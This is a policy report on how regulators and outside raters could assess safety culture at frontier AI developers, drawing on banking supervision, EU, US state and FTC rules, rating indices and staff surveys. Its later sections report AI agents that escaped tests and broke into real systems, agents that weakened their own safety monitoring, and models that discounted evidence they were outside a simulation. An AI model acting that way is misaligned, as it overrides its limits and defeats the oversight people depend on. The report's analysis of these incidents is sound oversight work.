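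The Dutch central bank discusses its findings with the board and follows up on the changes the board promises. Dutch law requires financial firms to operate soundly and ethically, and the central bank can issue binding instructions or reassess whether a director is fit for the job. Directors who could lose their jobs have good reason to take the psychologists seriously, but also to be careful about what they tell them. The FDA faces the same conflict between honesty and enforcement in its maturity assessments. The Dutch approach accepts this conflict instead of trying to separate the two.

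The central bank's publications on results are mainly case descriptions and lessons from its own experience. These make the method easier to understand, but they don't show whether banks with poor assessments later lost more money or broke more rules.

Australia's bank supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), has combined a legal duty with a survey. Its risk management standard, CPS 220, requires each board to form a view of the firm's risk culture, meaning how its people deal with risk, and to make sure the firm acts to correct any weakness. A board that has never considered its firm's risk culture is therefore in breach, although no rule sets a minimum quality for that culture.

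APRA took a much closer interest after scandals at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank. An inquiry in 2018 found that years of financial success had "dulled the senses" of the bank, which had neglected risks such as breaches of money-laundering law. Profit, like the injury rate at Texas City, looked good but did not measure how well the company managed its most serious risks. APRA made the bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital until it had carried out a plan to fix the problems, with an independent reviewer checking its progress. APRA lifted half of the requirement in 2020 and the rest in 2022.

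In 2021 APRA piloted a risk culture survey of staff at ten general insurers, and it later extended the survey to other kinds of financial firm. Because every firm gets the same questions, APRA can show a board how its staff's answers compare with those at similar firms. Such comparisons are harder under PDA's standard for drug makers, which lets each company choose its own method. APRA can also use the survey to look for differences between senior managers and other staff, and to decide where to ask more questions.

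A firm that scores above its peers may still have a poor culture if the whole industry does. APRA can respond to weak risk management by demanding more capital or giving directions, but a low survey score is not itself a breach. The Commonwealth Bank's release from its capital requirement is evidence that the bank completed its plan to the satisfaction of the reviewer and APRA, which is partly compliance, but it does not test the survey. To do that, APRA would have to compare each firm's answers with its later breaches and losses, as Morrow and colleagues did with nuclear plants.

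## What regulators can already ask AI developers about culture

Australia's bank supervisor requires boards to form a view of their firm's risk culture. The closest counterpart for AI developers is Measure 8.3 of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in which signatories promise to "promote a healthy risk culture". In the United States, state laws require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, began demanding internal documents and testimony in October 2026.

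### The seven indicators

Companies can voluntarily use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most advanced models, such as serious cyberattacks or a loss of human control. Measure 8.3, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also requires signatories to make sure that the people who manage these risks take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to them. The measure gives seven example indicators of a healthy culture. The table sorts them by whether they mainly concern documents, behaviour or opinion, and suggests what a regulator could ask to see.

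| Indicator | Mainly | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the safety framework to staff | Document | Emails to staff, recordings of meetings |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk | Behaviour | Minutes that record objections and what followed |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Document | Bonus rules, reporting lines |
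| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Opinion | Questions, response rates, results by team |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | Behaviour | A log of reports, with dates and outcomes |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year | Document | The policy and the yearly notice |
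| The company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities about systemic risks | Behaviour | What happened to those people's jobs and pay |

Some indicators fit more than one category. An organisation chart may show that the safety team reports directly to the board, while the team's head knows that the last person who delayed a launch didn't get promoted. A survey in which staff say they understand the framework records only their opinion of their understanding. A short quiz would test that understanding better.

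The documents are the easiest to check but the least informative, since a chief executive can send an email about the framework in five minutes. The behavioural indicators are closer to what a regulator wants to know, but they are vague. The Code doesn't define how many reports a year would mean that staff "actively" use a channel, and a high number could mean either that staff trust the channel or that the company has many problems.

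The last indicator is also narrow because, read literally, it protects only people who take information to the authorities or publish it. It doesn't cover the tester who tells her own manager that a new model scored just under the framework's limit. The second indicator, on challenging decisions, applies to her but doesn't address what happens to her afterwards.

### Examples, not requirements

The seven indicators in Measure 8.3 are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a company could rely on two or three of them or on evidence of its own. Measure 8.1, on who is responsible for risk, is much firmer. A company that adopts all four arrangements it lists, as appropriate to its risks, counts as complying. One is that the executive who monitors systemic risk must not also run research or product development. An official could check that from an organisation chart, but Measure 8.3 has no such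 test.

There are good reasons to leave the list open. A company with a four-person safety team can't survey the team anonymously, and nobody knows which of the seven indicators predicts accidents at AI developers. A compulsory survey score would also encourage companies to coach employees on their answers. But with an open list, two companies can both satisfy Measure 8.3 with evidence that can't be compared. PDA's quality culture standard left the same problem for drug plants.

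The survey indicator also gives companies a reason not to survey their staff. If a survey finds that 40 percent of staff are afraid to speak up, the company has a damaging document that a regulator may request, so a cautious lawyer might advise against running one. A regulator could reduce this problem by treating a bad result that the company acted on as better evidence than no result.

### Who has signed, and what the AI Office can demand

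The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, which includes Measure 8.3. Meta is not on the list. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no duties under the safety chapter, because it applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The experts who drafted it assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers.

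Meta still has to obey the AI Act, but it has made no promise about culture under the Code. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies outside the Code should expect to receive more requests for information and to give more detail (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

The Commission's AI Office oversees these companies. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Office can demand information, evaluate a model (with access to its source code if necessary), and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

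The power to demand information is the most useful one for judging culture. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents that companies must draw up under the Act, or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. If a signatory uses the Code to show that it complies, its survey results and log of internal reports probably qualify. The Code also requires signatories to keep track of key risk management decisions so they can provide evidence of them on request. The argument for requesting this material from Meta is weaker, because the Act's own rules on advanced models don't require a healthy risk culture.

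When the AI Office formally requests information, it must warn the company that it can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. This gives the Office an advantage over the FDA's maturity assessors, who can't penalize a company for a flattering account. But the Office probably can't use such a request to make a company run a survey it has never run. A weak culture is not in itself an offence, but a signatory that ignored Measure 8.3 would weaken its claim to comply through the Code and would have to show in some other way that it manages its risks.

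None of the powers Christoph describes is designed for talking to ordinary staff. The Dutch central bank's psychologists can watch a board meeting, but the AI Office may have to rely on the minutes, and the company may not have taken any.

### Has it asked about culture?

There is no public sign that it has. The Office prefers to begin with informal discussions with companies, which the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use its formal powers when these are not enough. Culture may have come up in those discussions.

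The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the safety questions covered protection against model theft, outside evaluators' access, how companies handle safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model after release. The question about recommendations comes closest to culture because it could reveal a habit of ignoring inconvenient advice, but it doesn't cover advice from the company's own staff. Some developers of advanced models received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

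During 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had escaped tests and broken into other organisations' systems. In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about such attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about a May incident in which its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository. The missing report is a compliance failure, but officials could also examine OpenAI's culture by asking for internal messages that would show whether anyone there knew a report was due, and what happened if they mentioned it.

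Lawyers disagree about how far the Office's powers extend to a model still in testing. The Commission told Soares that the duty to manage systemic risks applies from the start of a model's main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, points out that the Act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market. The dispute matters for culture because developers make the hardest decisions, such as whether to delay a launch over a doubtful test, before a product exists.

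The Office is also understaffed. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Code's drafters had asked for 100 in the AI safety unit. They had also recommended a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, and Mätzler reports that the Office has since launched one. This may be its best source on culture, because the information doesn't pass through the company first, but the Office will hear only from people who are unhappy and brave enough to write.

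### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework for their most advanced models (bill digest, CalMatters). They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Stronger protection for whistleblowers is another main part of the bill (California Legislature analysis). The attorney general enforces the law (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and the maximum civil penalty is $1 million (BillTrack50). Developers can be penalized for breaking their own frameworks.

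This makes the company's promises enforceable, but it also lets the company decide how much to promise. Suppose one developer's framework requires a senior review whenever a model scores within 10 percent of a danger limit, and another's requires action only above the limit. Both developers test a model that scores 3 percent below the limit and launch it without a review. Only the first has broken the law, although they behaved identically. This gives companies a reason to promise less when they revise their frameworks. The law does require the framework to cover internal governance, but a developer can meet that requirement by describing a committee.

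The state also has limited ways to check whether a company kept its promises. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 leaves out the annual third-party audits in an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. Some developers now let evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, but they do so voluntarily.

Incident reports fill only part of the gap. Most of the categories of critical safety incident in California's law require death, injury or a catastrophe that has begun, so most near misses don't count. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's hacking incident, and that the law's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, considers this narrowness a mistake. The EU's Code does a little better, requiring developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. A full report must also include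 any related patterns they have noticed, such as data on near misses. But a near miss that isn't followed by a serious incident may still never be reported to the regulator.

The whistleblower rules are the part of SB 53 most relevant to safety culture. A large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported a concern every month, and share reports with its directors every quarter. These records could show how long managers took to answer and whether anything changed, but the law doesn't require companies to send them to the state. The rules also cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments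 had narrowed eligibility.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, to oversee developers. The office's location could matter more than the shorter deadline, because bank supervisors are used to judging how a firm manages risk and not just whether it filed its reports. But the office will again rely mainly on frameworks that the developers wrote themselves.

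### Subpoenas and testimony

The FTC can look further into a company than regulators can under any of these laws. A spokesperson confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials, Curi reported for Axios in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. In *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), Curi adds that people at other AI companies, whom the FTC did not name, had received such demands too.

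Investigators who have both a company's marketing and its internal documents can compare what it says with what it does. If an advertisement says the safety team can stop any launch, but emails show managers overruling the team twice in a month, that is strong evidence about the culture. And an executive who has to testify can't send a well-prepared colleague instead.

However, the FTC's authority covers conduct that harms consumers and is unfair or deceptive, and a poor culture is neither by itself. If a company says nothing in public about its safety team, the agency has fewer claims to prove false. The FTC's demands for information also help it prepare for possible litigation, so witnesses will bring lawyers and volunteer little. Employees who expect their messages to be subpoenaed may stop writing down their doubts, which would harm both safety and the investigation.

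It is also a poor way to compare companies. Anthropic and OpenAI drew attention after they disclosed incidents, and a developer that hid its incidents, or never noticed them, would have drawn less. Politics may influence the choice of targets too. Anthropic warned investors that it expected disproportionate scrutiny from the government, although a company under investigation has an interest in calling the scrutiny disproportionate.

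### "90 percent of our staff feel able to raise concerns"

Suppose a developer with 2,000 employees gives a regulator this figure as evidence of a healthy risk culture. The company surveyed everyone, 1,000 people replied, and 900 of them agreed with the statement. Before relying on it, the regulator would need to know several things:

- What did the other 1,000 people think? Depending on their views, the true figure could be anywhere from 45 to 95 percent.
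- What did the safety staff say? Suppose 60 employees test models for dangerous abilities, 40 of them replied, and 22 agreed. That is 55 percent in the team that matters most, but the company-wide figure is still 90 percent because 878 of the other 960 respondents agreed.
- Who has left? If ten testers quit during the year because managers ignored them, and all ten would have disagreed, the figure for testers falls to 22 out of 50, or 44 percent.
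- What was the exact question? Staff may feel free to complain about working hours but not about a launch date. They may also feel able to raise a concern and think it pointless. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, told Soares that even staff at AI labs "feel powerless to control the pace of change". If he is right, many of them could still truthfully agree with the company's statement.
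- Who collected the answers, and could a manager work out who wrote them? In a team of six, a job title and a start date may be enough.
- What happened to the people who did raise concerns? If the company's log shows 30 reports, the regulator would want to know how many got an answer, how many changed a decision, and whether the people who made them still work there.
- What did the same question produce last year, and at other developers? If everyone else scores 97 percent, 90 is a warning.
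- Does the figure predict anything? With only ten developers to compare, a correlation between survey scores and later incidents would have to be stronger than about 0.63 to reach statistical significance. The strongest correlation between the overall culture score and any outcome in the American nuclear study was 0.45.

The AI Office could probably get most of this from a signatory, since the company's own records should contain everything except the comparison with other companies and the views of people who didn't reply or have left. California's attorney general has no routine right to it under SB 53. The FTC could demand it if the company had used the 90 percent figure to reassure customers.

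## What has been measured inside AI developers so far

The developer with the 90 percent figure was hypothetical, and real figures of that kind are scarce. Most published ratings of AI developers come from outsiders who read company documents. Evidence from inside the companies comes mainly from people who quit, reporters and, since October 2026, a few outside evaluators who work within them.

### Scores for safety frameworks

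Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. They did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, and adapted the criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion is risk culture. A framework scores 0 percent for no mention of it, 10 for a bare mention, 25 for partial treatment, 50 for moderate treatment, 75 for substantial detail, 90 for excellent treatment and 100 for exemplary treatment.

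NVIDIA got the highest score for risk culture, 75 percent. In its framework, the company wrote of "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of engineers, researchers and product managers. It also promised regular safety drills and interviews with engineering teams about early signs of risk. xAI and Anthropic each got 50 percent. xAI wrote that it might survey employees about future developments in AI, and Anthropic promised compulsory training in information security. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less.

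These scores measure what companies wrote. NVIDIA would get the same score whether it held excellent safety drills or none. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they take each framework at face value, so a careful company that publishes little can score below a careless one that publishes a lot. They also point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. They suggest that NVIDIA and other companies outside the five leading developers may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them.

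A company can also change its score by rewording its commitments. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several of its commitments and lost points. Its practice may have weakened too, or its lawyers may just have become more cautious.

The steps on the scale are large enough for one judgement to change the ranking. If the raters had scored NVIDIA one step lower on risk culture, it would have tied with xAI and Anthropic. The raters settled most disagreements by discussion, as the FDA's maturity assessors do, but they published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores so that others can check them. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42, which came third overall, to write its framework.

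### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on a wider range of evidence, including news reports, test results and a questionnaire for companies. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. On a scale where an A is 4.0, Anthropic got 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33.

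The governance grade comes closest to measuring culture. It covers the company's legal structure, its whistleblowing policy and its record of dealing with people who raise concerns. The institute scores each whistleblowing policy out of 10 on 29 points, such as whether staff can report anonymously. Stelling and colleagues also scored how well frameworks encourage staff to speak up, and their scores for xAI and OpenAI differ sharply from the institute's.

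| Company | Speaking up, in the framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 (Future of Life Institute) | Governance grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 5.7 | B |
| xAI | 75% | 1.0 | F |
| OpenAI | 25% | 5.4 | C |

The ratings differ mainly because the raters read different documents. xAI promises whistleblower protection in its framework but has not published a policy. OpenAI has a separate policy that forbids retaliation, which Stelling and colleagues did not count because they scored only frameworks. Neither set of ratings shows whether an xAI or OpenAI employee who objects to a launch is punished.

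The questionnaire has 35 questions, most of them multiple choice, and 16 are about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, while xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The companies knew that the institute would publish their answers, so they had an incentive to present themselves well. Some answers are still informative. When asked which of five kinds of concern its policy explicitly covers, OpenAI selected all but misleading regulators or the public about what its models can do.

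The institute can't check the companies' questionnaire answers and assumes that they are truthful. This matters most when the policy itself is secret. Google has not published its whistleblowing policy, but its answers earned it a 5.6, slightly more than OpenAI got for a published policy. All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work, for example by tracking how long investigations take and how many people suffer retaliation. A regulator would want these figures most, though a zero may only mean that a company publishes nothing about such tracking.

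The institute's benchmark for reporting culture calls for at least 70 percent of staff to agree in an anonymous survey that "I can raise safety concerns without fear", and for no credible case of retaliation in the past two years. The evidence the institute gave its experts on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta contains no such survey. Because the threshold applies to staff as a whole, a developer could also meet it easily even if many of its safety testers did not agree. The imaginary developer would meet it with 90 percent overall, although only 55 percent of its safety testers agreed.

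Without surveys, the experts had to rely on known disputes. Meta's policy scored 4.7, but its governance grade was D+, partly because Meta enforced an agreement that bars a former policy director from criticising the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. An engineer claims that Google DeepMind dismissed him for protesting against its military work. Google denies this. The institute also lists a Google sales employee's complaint about a manager's sexual conduct. The complaint was unrelated to AI, and a tribunal dismissed it.

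Counting disputes has the same weakness as counting near misses. The institute found no reported retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and its experts disagreed about whether that was a good sign or no evidence. The benchmark also favours companies with few leaks, assuming that they resolve problems internally, but a company whose staff are afraid to speak out will have few leaks too. The institute acknowledges that its method "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture".

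### Resignations, letters and news reports

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within a week in February 2026. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September. Fortune (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first".

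If Coxon is right, a survey could easily miss the problem at Anthropic. The EU Code suggests surveying staff on whether they understand the safety framework. Anthropic's staff would presumably do well, but his complaint is about what they do with that understanding. Anthropic replied that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its safety framework. Both may be good, but Anthropic's reply doesn't address his claim about the reasoning of the people who run them.

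The number of safety researchers who resign publicly is a poor measure of safety culture because it depends on how many the company employs. If one developer has 100 safety researchers and another has 5, and 3 percent of each group resign publicly every year, the first will have three public resignations a year and the second will have about one every seven years. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so a low number of these resignations there would not be reassuring.

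Contracts also affect who speaks. OpenAI once had clauses under which departing staff could lose their equity if they criticised the company. The dispute over those clauses led to the "Right to Warn" campaign of June 2024, in which AI workers called for stronger whistleblower rights. In July 2024 Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements. When a company uses such clauses, outsiders can't infer anything from former employees' silence. Contracts are one of the few parts of safety culture that a regulator can check easily, because it can read them.

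*OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) summarises an Axios report that current researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have publicly criticised their employers and pushed executives towards stronger safety measures. Their willingness to speak out is a good sign, but these are elite researchers whom rivals have tried to hire with pay packages worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars, and a junior tester on a work visa may feel less free to do so.

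Reporters can check stories against each other and protect their sources, which a company's own survey team can't always do. For *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company. They said Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 employees. A spokesperson told her the company remains true to its original vision. Five people can describe a problem accurately, but they can't establish how common it is among 5,000, and former employees may be more critical than those who stayed.

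Some of the criticism isn't about culture. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Someone could believe that because of Anthropic's strategy of building the most advanced AI to make it safer, even if every employee there felt free to report a mistake.

### The 82 percent survey

In October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a survey in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54 percent said they had done so more than once. Forty-two percent cited fear of an industry blacklist, and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity.

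The survey came from Movchan, a marketing agency, which would get more publicity from an alarming number than from a finding that most AI workers usually speak up. The number may still be accurate, but Movchan had less reason than a regulator would to look for a more ordinary explanation.

"AI workers" could include both a tester at OpenAI and someone who adds a chatbot to an insurance company's website, and there are far more of the latter. If 5 percent of respondents worked for the leading developers, the total could be 82 percent whether all of them or fewer than half had kept quiet. The way an agency finds respondents can also skew the result, and a bigger sample wouldn't fix either problem. People who join an online panel for a small payment may exaggerate their jobs to qualify, and people who answer a post about silence on AI safety have probably experienced it.

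The question was also broader than the headline. It covered "safety, capability, or accuracy" concerns, so it would count someone who noticed an inflated sales figure on a slide and said nothing. That is a failure of candour, but most readers wouldn't call it silence about AI safety.

Even with a perfect sample, the question would make a fairly open workplace look bad, because anyone who had kept quiet once in their career would answer "yes". Suppose every worker has had 17 concerns and had a 90 percent chance of raising each one. Then 83 percent will have kept quiet at least once (1 − 0.9^17) and 52 percent more than once, which is almost the same as Movchan's results. A workplace where people raised none of their concerns could produce similar figures if 82 percent of staff had ever had one. It would be more useful to ask each person about their latest concern, whether they raised it, and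 what happened next.

The reasons people gave may be the most useful part of the survey. Fear of losing equity is specific and points to something a company can change. But a regulator couldn't use the 82 percent figure to judge any particular developer, because it combines staff from many employers.

### Assessors inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

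OpenAI followed in mid-November by letting in METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Anthropic described broader access for one assessor, while OpenAI let in more organisations, which makes one group's blind spot less likely to go unnoticed.

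An embedded assessor could see things that no questionnaire would reveal. If a tester writes to her manager that a new model scored just under the framework's limit, the assessor may be able to read the message, see how long the reply took and ask the tester about it. But these assessors' announced task is to evaluate risks and safeguards, and their agreements don't give them the job of judging culture. Anthropic also has more than 800 employees for each of METR's six people, so those six will miss most conversations.

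Anthropic compared the arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners. The comparison is fair on access, but bank examiners get their powers from the law, so a bank can't remove them. METR is inside Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation. An assessor who wants to stay has some reason to be tactful, and one who works alongside the staff for a year may start to see things their way.

A company should be able to redact details that could help an attacker get past its monitoring, but it could also use redactions to hide an embarrassing email. Readers can't tell the difference unless the assessor is allowed to say that a redaction changed the overall impression the report gives. Delays also matter because developers release models so often that a report published three months late may describe a model the company has already replaced.

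### What METR saw that the public did not

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows how much non-public evidence can matter. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models being misaligned (roughly, pursuing aims their developers did not intend). In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR agreed with this conclusion as its best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

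This is a bit like finding that a refinery is unlikely to explode because it stores little fuel. That is good news for the neighbours, but it reveals little about how carefully people work there, and the protection shrinks as the refinery stores more fuel.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons to withhold them, since a published list of monitoring failures could also show how to avoid detection. But anyone who rated Anthropic's monitoring from the public version alone would probably have rated it too highly.

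One review can't show whether other developers' public documents give a more or less flattering picture than Anthropic's. Letting METR see its failures speaks in Anthropic's favour, but the episode makes it look worse than a company that shows its failures to nobody. Something similar happened to OpenAI in the AI Safety Index. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its own use of a new model, and it admitted that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The experts criticised this gap, but they couldn't criticise the other eight companies on the same point because those companies had disclosed nothing about it.

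### How companies report bad news

A developer's conduct is harder to fake than its safety framework. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

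A delay of about three months could mean that managers withheld the news, which would be a serious cultural failing, or that nobody at OpenAI had noticed the breach, which would be a failure of monitoring. To tell which, an investigator needs to know when someone at the company first learned of the breach, and internal messages are the best place to find that date.

By 16 October, OpenAI had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Four days later, it described two more recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that the company said it had no satisfying explanation. Admitting that is a better sign of its safety culture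 than a neat explanation would have been. A sceptic would reply that OpenAI became more open once governments had started asking questions.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

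Anthropic had been less frank with Congress. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a blog post (Mowshowitz, 2026), reproduces a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin about a letter in which Anthropic blamed the configuration error and played down the idea that its models had misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled this better. Anthropic's list of four incidents also omits one that British government testers reported, so outsiders can't assume that a company's own list is complete.

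Meta and Google have confirmed similar break-ins during their own tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Ranking the four companies by the number of incidents they have admitted would be misleading, because OpenAI's 19 cases and Anthropic's four cover different kinds of event, and a company that runs more agents or watches them more closely will find more misbehaviour.

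### Decisions that cost money

A company may reveal more about its priorities by giving up money or time for safety than by making any statement. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that each would act only if well-resourced competitors in several countries stopped at the same time. A company gives up almost nothing by making a promise with that condition. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause on their own.

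Anthropic has slowed down without waiting for anyone else. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

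A delay is better evidence of a strong safety culture if a company that cared less would have been unlikely to delay. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a developer has a strong safety culture and a 50 percent chance that it has a weak one. If 60 percent of strong-culture companies would delay in this situation but only 20 percent of weak-culture ones would, seeing a delay should raise the probability of a strong culture to 75 percent. If delaying is easy enough that 50 percent of weak-culture companies would do it too, the probability rises only to 55 percent.

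Anthropic may have sacrificed fairly little by delaying. Its researchers and computers are still busy with smaller-scale research. The announcement was also good publicity, coming 11 days after the company's shares began trading, when more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That estimate concerns the benefit to the world, though, and a six-week delay could still hurt a company racing its competitors.

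The delay also reflects a choice by the chief executive, Amodei, who could choose differently next year. It doesn't show what would happen if a tester asked for six more weeks and he wanted to launch. A case in which managers accepted an unwelcome request from their staff would be better evidence of culture, but companies rarely publicise such cases.

Amodei and Calvin have each tried to judge Anthropic's safety culture by listing its decisions, and Mowshowitz reproduces their exchange. Amodei lists decisions that required sacrifices, including support for California's safety law, strict filters on biology questions, a delayed release of the Mythos model and a clash with the Pentagon. Calvin's list includes $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the decision to drop the unilateral commitment to pause. Amodei replied that the deals and research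 spending were ordinary business and that the framework had needed more flexibility. Mowshowitz thinks the decisions on Amodei's list did require large sacrifices, but that other considerations forced several of them. He calls Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

Both men chose their examples after the fact, one to defend the company and the other to criticise it. A critic and a defender could draw up similar lists for OpenAI or Google, and the length of each list would mostly depend on how much time each person spent on it.

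## How a culture assessment of AI developers could work

To do better than Amodei and Calvin, an assessor would need a rule for choosing which decisions to examine, and access to decisions that companies don't publicise. Researchers have proposed outside assessments of this kind but have said little about how to carry one out.

In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Wasil, Clymer and colleagues argued that developers of high-risk AI should have to show a regulator that their activities keep certain risks below set limits. One illustrative limit was a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons. Most of the evidence would be technical, but a developer could also submit evidence of its safety culture, or "sufficiently high scores" from independent assessors. They modelled this on the International Atomic Energy Agency's reviews of nuclear facilities, in which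 teams watch operations, read documents, interview and survey staff, and look at the organisation's past decisions.

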